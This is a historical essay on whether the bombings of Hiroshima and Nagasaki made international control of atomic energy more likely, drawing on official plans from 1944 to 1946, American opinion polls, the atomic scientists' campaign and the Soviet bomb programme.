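The Interim Committee had drafted the government's public statements before the bombings, so Truman's announcement of 6 August promised recommendations on how atomic power could help keep the peace, but it contained no plan. Wu (1972), in a study for the US Congress, traces the first public outline of American policy to two addresses Truman gave in October. On the 3rd he told Congress that he hoped for international arrangements under which countries would, if possible, renounce the bomb. He said he would talk to Britain and Canada first, then to other nations.

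Bush wrote most of the detail that followed. On 5 November he gave Byrnes a plan that Zaidi and Dafoe regard as the first to proceed by stages and end with the United States giving up its weapons. The United Nations would first set up an agency to spread scientific information. It would then create an inspection system, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials, factories and finally the most secret techniques. At the end, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

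Byrnes wanted to know what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, suggested that it keep making the explosive material but store it as bars. Once an international inspection system existed, the United States would invite inspectors to see the bars. It would need time to turn them into bombs, so other countries would have less reason to fear a sudden attack. General Groves's signature is striking, given his confidence in a long American monopoly.

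Truman, Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada issued their joint declaration on 15 November (Truman Library, 1945). They asked for a United Nations commission that would work by stages, as Bush had suggested, starting with the exchange of scientists and information and then moving to raw materials. They gave it four tasks, which the General Assembly adopted with little change two months later. They did not say when the United States would disarm, and they conceded that no safeguards could by themselves stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

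Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that turned Bush's plan into a proposal for Moscow. They kept his stages but allowed countries to begin one before finishing the last. That made the plan easier to start but worried those who thought the strict sequence protected America. Byrnes took the draft to the Moscow conference in December and won Soviet agreement to a commission. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Byrnes had shut out some powerful and sceptical members of Congress, who then worked to undermine the policy.

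The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) records that on 7 January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson and four others, including Bush, Conant and Groves, to study the "controls and safeguards" the country would need. They turned for technical advice to David Lilienthal's consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, a former adviser to the Interim Committee. The people who designed the 1946 plan were therefore largely the same people who had thought about control in secret. Wellerstein thinks Bohr also influenced the plan through Oppenheimer.

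The consultants finished their report by the middle of March. They had decided that inspection alone would not work, and they preferred international ownership because any uranium mine not run by the international authority would then be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what a mine's owners meant to do with the ore, as they would if countries could legally mine it. Acheson's committee insisted on a transition by steps, and the consultants checked their proposed steps against the promises the government had already made, as the extract in Atomic Archive shows.

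### Old ideas and new ones

The table sets out the main proposals in order. The first five date from before Hiroshima.

| Date | Proposal | Who had seen it | Inspection | International ownership | Staged disarmament | Sanctions | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bohr's memorandum | Roosevelt; later Stimson's office | Supervision of major industrial and military undertakings | None | None | None specified | Private advice, rejected |
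| September 1944 | Bush–Conant memorandum | Stimson and a few advisers | Access to all atomic sites | None | None | None specified | Advisers' paper, never sent to Roosevelt |
| 6 June 1945 | Stimson's briefing for the Interim Committee | Truman and the committee | International committee with full powers | None | None | None specified | Tentative advice |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck Report | Scientists in Chicago; Stimson's office and advisers | Agents at uranium mines, or accounts for all uranium | None | None | None specified | Unofficial |
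| July 1945 | Bush–Conant paper on the United Nations | Interim Committee | UN mechanism; details not in the committee's notes | Not in the notes | Not in the notes | Not in the notes | Tentative, deferred |
| 5 November 1945 | Bush plan | Byrnes and other officials | UN system, introduced gradually | None | Yes, at the last stage | None specified | Adviser's plan |
| 15 November 1945 | Truman–Attlee–King declaration | The public | Yes, details left to a commission | None | A goal, with no timetable | None specified | Policy of three governments |
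| December 1945 | Cohen–Pasvolsky draft | Byrnes, then the Soviet government | UN system | None | Yes, with overlapping stages | None specified | State Department plan |
| March 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | The public | Yes, for activities left to nations | Yes, for all dangerous activities | Yes | Deliberately omitted | Published for discussion, not as policy |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch Plan | The public | Yes | Ownership or management of dangerous plants | Yes | Yes, with no veto | US policy |
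| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan | The public | A committee to monitor compliance | None | No, all bombs destroyed within three months | National laws, with the veto kept | Soviet policy |

Inspection and scientific exchange were clearly old ideas by 1946. The Franck Report, written by the Committee on Political and Social Problems, described the mechanics of control in more detail than the other papers written before Hiroshima. It suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore through agents at the mines. If countries trusted each other enough to allow unlimited production, the board could instead account for every pound mined. Even the link with the United Nations predates the bombings, though only by a few weeks.

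Staged disarmament first appeared in November 1945, but its absence from earlier papers means little. The United States had no bombs to give up until July 1945, so Bush and Conant had no reason in 1944 to work out a timetable for giving them up.

International ownership of atomic plants was the most original idea in the 1946 plans. The consultants reached it through a technical argument about what inspectors could detect, which did not depend on the bombing of Hiroshima. Oppenheimer and his colleagues could in principle have made that argument a year earlier. But nobody had then asked a group of experts to work on the problem full time, and Byrnes would hardly have set up such a study for a policy the government had not announced. The bombings may therefore have contributed to the idea indirectly, by helping to make international control official policy.

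People had already suggested international ownership of other technologies. Zaidi and Dafoe think the closest comparison with atomic control is the 1920–1945 campaign to place aviation under international control. Wellerstein doubts that its advocates had much influence on Bohr, Bush and Conant, who seem to have developed their ideas independently and in secret. He makes an exception for Leo Szilard, who liked the idea of an international "air police" and probably got it from the novelist H. G. Wells.

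The proposals' official standing changed the most after August 1945. Before Hiroshima, a proposal could fail because Stimson was busy, Roosevelt was inattentive or two members of a committee were in Germany. By mid-November, three heads of government had publicly committed themselves to international control. A paper published by the State Department shows that early in 1946 even the staff of the Joint Chiefs had to prepare military advice for the American representative on the new UN commission. Officials who disliked control could still weaken the policy, but they could no longer end it by ignoring it.

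Public knowledge of the bomb was also new. Franck's group had complained in June 1945 that a few scientists knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Secrecy had protected officials from public pressure and kept the scientists from building support outside the project. Lilienthal's consultants wrote for readers who had been hearing about the bomb for seven months.

### Four causes at once

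It is hard to say how much of this change the bombings caused, because so much else happened at the same time. Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, Japan surrendered in August, and the Charter took effect in October. The American government also disclosed its secret project as soon as it had used the bomb. Newspapers carried an official history supplied by the War Department the next morning, according to Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror*, and the government published the basic science a few days later in a report by the physicist Henry Smyth.

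Zaidi and Dafoe find that no other armament of the 1940s was the subject of proposals as radical as those for atomic energy. Bush had privately wanted to start with germ weapons, and the November declaration called for eliminating all weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", but nobody produced an equivalent of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for biological weapons. The end of the war and the founding of the United Nations should have encouraged plans to control weapons of every kind, so they cannot explain the difference on their own. Something about atomic energy in particular must have mattered, but that could have been the bombings, the disclosure or the physics itself.

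The pace of events fits the enabling claim quite well. Officials did nothing with the Bush–Conant memorandum in the ten months between September 1944 and Hiroshima, but Truman, Attlee and King issued their declaration a little over three months after the bombing. The surrender could explain some of this, because officials who were no longer fighting a war had more time to think about the peace. The Interim Committee had also put off the United Nations paper only until its members returned from Potsdam, so it would probably have taken up the subject in August or September anyway.

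Plans for disclosure also predated Hiroshima. Bush told Roosevelt in September 1944 that the government should reveal almost everything about the project when the war ended or when it used the bomb, and the president was glad that Bush was preparing for this. The public would eventually have learned of the weapon anyway, but the bombings determined when and how.

The reasons that leaders gave are mixed evidence. Truman, Attlee and King opened their declaration with the weapon's power and the lack of any defence or lasting monopoly. They could have made these points after Trinity alone, and Stimson had told Truman much of this in April. They did not name Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They came closest near the end, where they said that the "terrible realities" of science applied to destruction would make every nation feel more urgently the need to prevent war. Conant had hoped for roughly this effect,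 though the leaders wrote it as a prediction about other governments.

Byrnes's change of position also counts against the enabling claim. He had opposed an early approach to the Soviets, and his support mattered more than Bush's because he ran American foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe say he accepted the cooperative plan once he saw that the atomic bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. If that is why he changed his mind, the suffering in Japan had little to do with it.

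### If the United States had announced the bomb without using it

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the reception of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to four conditions: fear of the weapon, exhaustion after the war, the mood for new international institutions, and the prestige of the scientists, who had organised in support of international control.

If Truman had announced the bomb at the end of the war without dropping it on a city, the timing would have depended on when Japan surrendered. Stimson wrote in 1947 that planners had expected major fighting to last until late 1946 if the United States had to invade. He was defending the decision to use the bomb, and historians still argue about whether Japan would have surrendered sooner, perhaps after the Soviet Union declared war. The announcement might have come in the autumn of 1945 or more than a year later.

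The exhaustion would still have been there, and an invasion would have made it worse. The new institutions would also have existed, because governments had designed the Bretton Woods system in 1944 to manage the world economy and had agreed on the United Nations Charter before the Trinity test. But a later announcement might have missed the best moment for negotiation. Soviet-American relations deteriorated through 1946, and both governments would have been less receptive to a plan first proposed at the end of that year.

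The scientists' prestige is harder to judge. Even without Hiroshima, they would have become famous once the government revealed what they had built, and some of them, such as Franck's group, were ready to campaign. But much of their standing came from the belief that they had helped to win the war. In March 1945 Stimson had to reassure Roosevelt because a well-known public servant feared that Bush and Conant had sold the president "a lemon". If the army had spent about two billion dollars on a weapon it never used, Congress might have questioned the scientists about the cost before asking their advice on foreign policy.

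Without Hiroshima, people would still have feared the weapon, but less. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the fear partly to amazement at how quickly the scientists had built the bomb, which led many people to expect equally rapid progress to follow. Disclosure alone could have produced that reaction. It could also have raised the hopes for cheap electricity and new medicines that persuaded people a simple ban would waste something valuable. But many people in 1946 believed that the next major war would wipe out cities and kill millions. They already knew from Tokyo and Dresden that fleets of bombers could burn a city. Without Hiroshima, they would have had to take the government's word that a single aircraft could now do it with one bomb.

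## Did the bombings make the American public want international control?

Most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb as the weapon that was finishing the war with Japan. Between 10 and 15 August 1945, George Gallup's polling institute asked them whether they approved or disapproved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities". 85 per cent approved and 10 per cent disapproved (Gallup, 2005). Franck's committee had expected some of the revulsion to come from Americans, but at first very little did.

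Other pollsters offered people more choices. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1945) collected that autumn's surveys for *Public Opinion Quarterly*. In *Fortune* magazine's survey, 53.5 per cent thought the United States had been right to use its two bombs on cities. Another 22.7 per cent would have quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. Only 13.8 per cent would have dropped one on an unpopulated place first, and 4.5 per cent would have used no atomic bombs.

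In 1945, 69 per cent of Americans told Gallup that developing the bomb was a good thing, and 17 per cent said it was a bad thing. George Gallup wrote that September that the public knew the bomb threatened mankind, but associated it with the end of the war and future uses of atomic energy. Many people therefore saw Hiroshima as a victory at least as much as a warning.

The bomb was secret until 6 August 1945, so pollsters could not ask the public about controlling it before then. The closest before-and-after comparison comes from more general questions, and the answers changed little. The share of Americans who wanted their country to take an active part in world affairs was 76 per cent in March 1943, 73 per cent in May 1944 and 71 per cent in October 1945. The share who expected the United States to fight another war within 25 years was 42 per cent in July 1945 and 44 per cent in September.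 So the bombings did not convert Americans to international cooperation, which most of them already favoured. But in these questions pollsters were not asking whether people would let foreign inspectors into American factories.

### Control, but not the secret

When pollsters asked Americans what should happen to the bomb, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis on American opinion and arms control, reprints dozens of these questions. Many came from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which also polled confidentially for the State Department.

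| Date | Question, in short | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | For defence, rely on making better atomic bombs, or on the world organisation to stop every country from using them? | 43% better bombs, 48% world organisation | Jackson |
| October 1945 | Put the secret of making bombs under the UN Security Council, or keep it? | 17% Security Council, 71% keep it | Jackson |
| March 1946 | Should the world organisation pass and enforce a law that no country can make atomic bombs? | 72% yes | Graham |
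| March 1946 | Should international inspectors be able to search any property in any country? | 75% yes | Graham |
| April 1946 | Put the secret under the Security Council, or keep it? | 25% Security Council, 68% keep it | Graham |
| Summer 1946 | Should there eventually be international control, or should each country be free to make bombs? | 58% international control | Graham |
| October 1946 | Put the secret under the Security Council, or keep it? | 18% Security Council, 75% keep it | Graham |
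| November 1946 | Should the United States stop making bombs and destroy those it has, to prove its good intentions? | 68% no | Graham |

Many people must have backed both control and secrecy. If 72 per cent wanted a world law against making bombs and 68 per cent wanted to keep the secret, at least 40 per cent wanted both, unless many changed their minds between March and April.

A person could consistently want a law and inspectors but refuse to hand over the instructions for building the bomb until both were in place. Truman took roughly this position in a radio address on 9 August 1945, when he said that Britain and the United States would not reveal the secret until they had found a way to control the bomb. The Baruch Plan would also have released information in stages. Gallup's question only let people choose between giving the secret away and keeping it, so they could not say they would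 share it once controls were in place.

Still, many people misunderstood the proposal. Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews from June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini. A third of the public could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. The rest were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries.

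The word "secret" was misleading, since the Smyth Report had already described the basic physics and the main production sites, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most people also expected the secret not to last. In October 1945, 65 per cent told Gallup that other nations would develop atomic bombs, and only 22 per cent thought the United States could keep the secret. Eberhart found the same belief in 1946 and concluded that people had absorbed the fact without thinking about what followed from it. But some may have thought about it and decided that the secret was worth keeping even if it would last only five years.

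Support also fell when questions dealt more directly with what a treaty would require. In February 1947 NORC asked which conditions people would accept once a control system was running. Sixty-seven per cent would accept UN inspectors, 53 per cent would stop making bombs, and 51 per cent would put American atomic factories under an international agency. Only 40 per cent would give the agency all the information it needed, and only 39 per cent would destroy the existing bombs. Baruch had promised that the United States would do both at the end of the process.

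NORC asked only the 72 per cent who already favoured a world law whether they would accept even the destruction of the American stockpile. Graham says that a majority would have accepted this early in 1946, but a bare majority of those asked would be little more than a third of the public.

### How worried people were

Polls from late 1945 seem to show that Americans feared the atomic bomb, but few named controlling it as the top problem. Eighty-three per cent saw a "very real danger" that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's city dwellers in another world war, and 59 per cent saw a real danger of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years. When Gallup asked in October about the most important problem of the coming year, 42 per cent said jobs and 2 per cent said controlling the atomic bomb.

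Eberhart's interviews help to explain the difference. Half the people said they were not worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason to think they were safe, such as the American monopoly or the hope of a defence. Most of the others said that they were busy, that they could do nothing about the bomb, or that it was a problem for the government and the scientists. One compared living with the bomb to living in earthquake country, where there was no point in lying awake every night.

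By 1946 almost everyone accepted that the bomb could destroy a city, but knowing this did not lead most people to demand change, as Conant and Teller had hoped it would. Eberhart, however, expected that a threatening incident would quickly change the public mood.

### The scientists' campaign

The atomic scientists tried to turn this distant fear into a political demand. They formed associations at the project's laboratories in the autumn of 1945, and by the end of the year several groups were calling for international control, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. The Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December. In March 1946 the movement produced *One World or None*, a short book of essays by Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and others. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, used his essay to describe a similar bomb falling on New York.

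This campaign came too late to have started the official policy. Truman had raised the subject with Congress on 3 October, and the three-power declaration came a few weeks before the *Bulletin* first appeared. *One World or None* came out the same month that Lilienthal's consultants finished their report, so it could hardly have shaped the report, though it could win readers for it. The *Bulletin* printed the Franck Report on 1 May, six weeks before Baruch's speech, and the broadcaster Raymond Swing gave it national airtime, according to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026).

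John Hersey's "Hiroshima", probably the most famous account of the bombing, came later still. It filled the whole *New Yorker* issue of 31 August 1946 and told the story through six survivors. Baruch had presented his plan eleven weeks earlier, so the article could not have prompted it.

The polls show no sign that Hersey built support for the plan while the UN Atomic Energy Commission was still discussing it. The share of people willing to put the secret under the Security Council fell from 25 per cent in April to 18 per cent in October. But the share of Americans who called the bomb's development a bad thing had risen from 17 to 38 per cent by 1947, and Hersey and the scientists may both have contributed to that.

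American Heritage also says that approval of the bombings halved within two years. *Fortune*'s survey of September 1948, which Graham reprints, suggests a much smaller fall, from 76 per cent in the similar survey of 1945 to 66 per cent. The 1948 figure combines the 51 per cent who thought the country had used the bomb in about the right way and the 15 per cent who thought it should have used more bombs.

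The scientists had more influence as advisers than as campaigners. Oppenheimer helped write the American plan, but Graham finds no record of senior officials mentioning pressure from outside groups when they discussed international control. The scientists' associations also spent much of their first winter campaigning over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States, which Congress settled in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

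### Did fear help the case for more bombs?

The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' use of fear also fed support for a stronger arsenal. The scientists told people that they faced destruction and that only a world agreement could save them. People who believed the warning but gave up on an agreement would still have been frightened, and could have seen more American bombs as the obvious alternative.

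A voter cannot choose between an international agreement and a national arsenal on fear alone. An agreement fails if a rival cheats, and an arsenal fails if it does not deter an attack. If an attack would do twice as much harm, the expected harm doubles under both policies, and the voter still has to judge which is more likely to fail. But fear does make some sacrifices easier to accept. If foreign inspectors are let into American factories, the country gives up the same amount of independence however powerful the bomb is, so that loss looks smaller as the danger grows. Conant relied on this effect when he argued for using the bomb.

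Conant also worried about frightening people too much. American Heritage quotes him comparing the problem to that of a doctor treating diabetes, who has to scare the patient into following a diet without causing so much despair that the patient gives up on it. But a very frightened patient may still keep to the diet if it seems likely to work, and the same is probably true of voters considering a treaty.

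Several polls fit Boyer's argument. Time reported that the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea had fallen to 55 per cent, but the share who wanted to keep making bombs had risen from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent. Trust in the Soviet Union had also fallen. In August 1945, when it had just joined the fight against Japan, 56 per cent of Americans trusted it to cooperate after the war, according to Graham's figures, but only 38 per cent did in October. In November 1946, only 28 per cent thought that giving up America's bombs would help bring about an agreement with Moscow.

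Eberhart noticed that the scientists' message could also have backfired because many people found the bomb's power reassuring. They thought no government would dare to start a war in which it might be used. The more vividly the scientists described an atomic attack, the more convincing this idea may have become.

However, the polls do not show that the scientists caused the change. Trust in the Soviet Union had dropped before the *Bulletin* or *One World or None* existed, and that distrust could have increased support for the arsenal without the scientists' campaign. Even in the summer of 1946, half the public was not worried about the bomb, so the campaign had not terrified the country. And if the message had backfired, the people who paid most attention to public affairs, such as college graduates, should have turned against international control first. But in February 1947, 64 per cent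 of college graduates supported it, compared with 55 per cent of the public. Education could explain that gap as easily as the scientists' arguments could, but the gap is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Boyer's claim.

Graham may also overstate how far opinion moved towards building bombs. He says that opposition to building them fell from 48 per cent in 1945 to about a quarter by November 1946. But the 48 per cent had said they preferred to rely on the world organisation for defence. They were not asked whether the United States should stop making bombs in the meantime, and many of them might have said no.

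Many Americans supported international control without trusting the Soviet Union. In the NORC survey of summer 1946, 58 per cent favoured control, but only 30 per cent thought the Soviet Union could be trusted to cooperate. These views are compatible, since inspectors are most useful against a government one does not trust. In the survey of February 1947, respondents chose between statements about control. Twenty-eight per cent thought it had a very good chance of working and wanted to try it. Another 32 per cent gave it only a fair chance but still wanted to try. Fifteen per cent also gave it a fair chance but did not want the risk, and 13 per cent thought it could not work. Many people were willing to try control with only a modest hope of success, as long as the United States did not have to disarm first.

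### Opinion and policy

Graham argues that public opinion forced a reluctant administration to negotiate. He points out that most of Truman's cabinet opposed international control, but that nobody made an explicit case against holding talks. Attlee was urging Truman to negotiate, partly under pressure from his own party and the British public. Byrnes was reading the State Department's confidential polls, and in December 1945, the month he went to Moscow, NORC completed a poll within 24 hours at his personal request. Graham thinks these polls reinforced Byrnes's growing support for control.

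The dates only partly support this argument. The surveys that Graham cites as evidence of overwhelming public support come from December 1945 and March 1946, after Truman had committed himself to international control in October and November. The September survey was almost evenly split, and large majorities in Gallup's polls opposed sharing the secret. So the polls may have encouraged Byrnes before the Moscow conference, but they do not show that the public influenced Truman. The dates are also a problem for Graham's suggestion that Baruch could easily weaken international ownership because only a slim majority supported it. The polls showing that majority began in February 1947, eight months after Baruch presented his plan.

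The evidence is better that public opinion limited what officials could propose. According to Graham, Truman's cabinet discussed polling on the atomic secret when it first debated international control in September 1945. Opponents then told the press, inaccurately, that supporters of control wanted to share the secret. Truman denied this, but supporters spent the following months explaining that they were not proposing to share it.

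The public also knew little about the plan. Only 29 per cent had heard of it in the summer of 1946, and about half had by the following February (Graham gives both 45 and 55 per cent). The negotiations never produced a treaty, so senators never had to find out whether voters would support one.

Baruch watched the polls and the newspapers more closely than his critics did. When a member of his delegation suggested ending the talks, Baruch said the talks had to continue until the public "come to the opinion we have". Graham interprets this opinion as the belief that no agreement was possible and the United States would have to rely on its bombs.

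## Did the bombings harden Washington and Moscow?

An agreement on atomic energy needed Stalin's consent, and neither American polls nor Soviet citizens had much influence over him. Whether the bombings hardened the two governments therefore depends on what officials in Washington and Moscow did after August 1945. The bombings could have made the Soviet government more determined to build a bomb, made each side trust the other less, or changed the terms each would offer. Any of these effects could have occurred without the others. In 1946 the United States proposed international control while still making bombs, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban while trying to make its first.

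### The Soviet programme before Hiroshima

Stalin's government began work on atomic weapons almost three years before the bombing of Hiroshima. On 28 September 1942, with German troops inside Stalingrad, it issued the decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which told the Academy of Sciences to resume research on nuclear fission. The Academy had to set up a special laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

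Soviet spies later supplied a detailed description of the American bomb. On 10 July 1945, six days before the Trinity test, the state security chief Vsevolod Merkulov wrote to Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, that the Americans would set off their first bomb that month. In the National Security Archive's translation, *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), Merkulov described a five-kilogram ball of plutonium inside an aluminium shell and a thick layer of explosive, essentially the design used on Nagasaki. He put its force at 5,000 tons of TNT, a quarter to a third of the true figure. He reported that the Americans had 6.5 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one such bomb. The letter's Russian editors think Beria may well have passed this on to Stalin before the Potsdam conference, though they have not found the original.

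Stalin therefore probably learned little from Truman's vague remark at Potsdam about a powerful new weapon. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was there, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin responded by talking of having Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, speed up the work. The historian Gregg Herken, whom Pruitt quotes in a History.com article, also says that Stalin immediately told his subordinates to make Kurchatov work faster. If Zhukov remembered correctly, Stalin already wanted to speed up the project about two weeks before Hiroshima.

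The Soviet atomic project was still small when the bombs fell on Japan. In May 1945 the government had ordered more uranium ore and told officials to finish, by January 1946, a new institute in Moscow that would extract uranium for Kurchatov's first experimental reactor. The Soviet Union had no working reactor and no plant for making bomb material. Stalin had not ordered a full-scale effort, despite nearly three years of research and excellent intelligence.

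### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a Special Committee under Beria in charge of everything from prospecting for uranium to producing an atomic bomb (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Its members included Georgy Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the party; Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency; and the leading physicists Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa.

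The decree turned a research project into a branch of heavy industry. A new First Main Directorate would run the laboratories and factories, and Stalin moved Boris Vannikov from the munitions ministry to head it. The Special Committee would decide how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and the planners would enter the cost in the budget as "special expenditures". Nobody could interfere in the Directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the Directorate should take over. Stalin also wanted uranium from Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and he told Beria to organise more spying on atomic bombs and the uranium industry abroad.

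The decree gives no reason for its timing. Stalin reportedly told Kurchatov and Vannikov that August that Hiroshima had shaken the whole world and destroyed the balance, and that they must provide a bomb as soon as possible. Historians often cite this remark, but it comes second-hand from a Soviet account published decades later, so its wording doesn't deserve much weight. The date of the decree is better evidence, and it is consistent with Hiroshima having prompted the decision.

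*Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway 1994), the standard Western history of the Soviet project, dates the crash programme to the weeks after Hiroshima. The programme may have been a response to the bomb's use or to the proof that such a weapon was feasible. The timing cannot separate these two causes, because Truman revealed the bomb and its use on the same day. The end of the war could also have prompted the programme. Japan announced its surrender five days before the decree that launched it, and Stalin could then spare the engineers and factories that had been supplying his armies. Vannikov, for example, moved from munitions to atomic energy.

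Stalin did not need to know much about the victims to act. In September, the Soviet embassy in Tokyo collected eyewitness descriptions and Japanese newspaper reports from the two cities. The cover note on the Wilson Center Digital Archive's copy of this material, *Atomic Bomb* (1945), lists Stalin and Beria among the recipients and is dated 22 November, three months after the decree.

In public, Soviet spokesmen played down the bomb. Time's *First Atomic Returns* reports that the government newspaper *Izvestia* angrily denied that the bomb had caused Japan's surrender and credited the Soviet declaration of war instead. But in November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, promised an audience in Moscow that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too, "and many other things".

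The date of the first Soviet test does not show that the bombing of Hiroshima sped up the Soviet programme. Kurchatov's team tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima and only a few weeks outside the three or four years that Franck's committee had forecast. The committee was assuming an arms race and did not estimate how long a country in no hurry would take. Bush and Conant had also forecast three or four years in September 1944, before anyone had decided to bomb a city. The Soviets also saved time by copying. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Stalin chose to follow the American method of making bombs.

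The bombings probably strengthened Stalin's determination to build a bomb, since he gave the project far more resources within two weeks. But his agents had described the plutonium bomb to Moscow before Trinity, and would presumably have reported that the test had worked. He would then have had a strong reason to expand the programme even without the bombings, though nobody can say how many months or years later he would have done so.

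### How Stalin read the attack

The effect on trust depends more on how Stalin understood the bombing. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview for American public television, Holloway says that Stalin and his colleagues saw it as directed against them. Japan was clearly going to lose, and Soviet troops were already moving to the Far East to join the war and secure territory there. The attack seemed unnecessary to the Soviet leaders, who thought the Americans wanted to deny them that territory and frighten them into accepting American terms in Europe.

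Holloway thinks Stalin responded by becoming even harder to deal with, because he believed that if he made a concession, the Americans would conclude that the bomb was working as a threat and ask for another concession. Holloway's account is some of the best evidence for the hardening claim, because it concerns the attack itself and not just the existence of the weapon. Stalin's suspicion had some basis, since Byrnes did hope the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

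It is less clear that Stalin would have cooperated without the bombings. In a sombre speech at the Bolshoi Theatre in February 1946, he argued, following Lenin, that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed. He also promised heavy investment in industry and science. Holloway thinks Western readers found the speech more warlike than Stalin intended, but its theory of war was decades older than the bomb.

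Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that the bomb pushed the two countries towards confrontation because Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use it against him. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on their book, add that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and thought larger conventional forces could make up for a lack of bombs. These views are easier to reconcile if he worried less about an imminent attack than about what the Americans would demand while only they had the bomb.

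By the time the two governments presented their plans, Stalin was building up arms while negotiating. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed destroying all atomic weapons, the Soviet Council of Ministers adopted *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946). The resolution set out work on two bombs, one modelled on the Trinity device and the other on the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

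Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, shows from Soviet cables that Stalin supervised the diplomacy closely. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet Union on this point, and suggested calling for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later.

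This was a real change of position, but Holloway does not take it to mean that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from profiting politically from its monopoly, which required a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his. He was in a good position to know, though he was speaking long after the talks had failed. His explanation depends on the United States having the bomb, whether or not it had used it on Japan.

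The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a different reason, that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. He was not very close in 1946, when his scientists were still struggling to build an experimental reactor. But having so far to go may have made him even less willing to let foreigners inspect the programme.

### Stimson's warning

Stimson predicted much of this on 11 September 1945, without knowing about the decree Stalin had signed three weeks earlier. At Potsdam he had discussed with Truman whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. He now told Truman that the United States could not use the bomb to pressure the Soviet Union into becoming freer, because the Soviets would resent the demand too much. He expected their attitude to individual liberty to change slowly, and he did not want to wait for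 that before approaching them.

In the memorandum, Stimson wrote that many people saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet influence in Europe and that the Soviet government must have noticed. He warned that if the United States merely went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He expected a secret and rather desperate arms race, and thought it might already have begun.

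Stimson admitted that approaching the Soviets early was a gamble, because it might help them make bombs a little sooner. But he cared less about whether they took four years or twenty than about whether they would be cooperative when they succeeded. He thought the only way to make a man trustworthy was to trust him.

Stimson wanted the United States to talk to the British and then make a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs, and none of the three countries would use one unless all of them agreed. France, China and the United Nations would come in later. Stimson considered this order the most important part of his plan because he did not think the Soviets would take seriously a proposal from a conference full of small nations. Within weeks Truman chose to consult Britain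 and Canada first, and the three governments then went to the United Nations.

Stimson's terms were less generous than his tone suggested. The Soviet Union would have had to stop work on a bomb before it had made one, while the American bombs stayed in storage in the United States. He did not mention inspection, although he had told Truman in April and again in June that control would require it.

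Stimson also blamed the likely arms race less on the bombings than on how the United States might behave after them. He thought the use of the bomb would help persuade the Soviets to accept American proposals. The world had accepted it as a product of American initiative and industry, he wrote, and this was "a most potent lever." He had given up on using the bomb to change Soviet society, but he still expected its prestige to influence Soviet diplomacy. His memorandum therefore contains some support for the enabling claim, though people usually quote it for the opposite view.

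### The cabinet debate of 21 September

Truman's cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the summary in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson argued that they had no secret to give away, because it would get out anyway. Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, saw no alternative to Stimson's approach.

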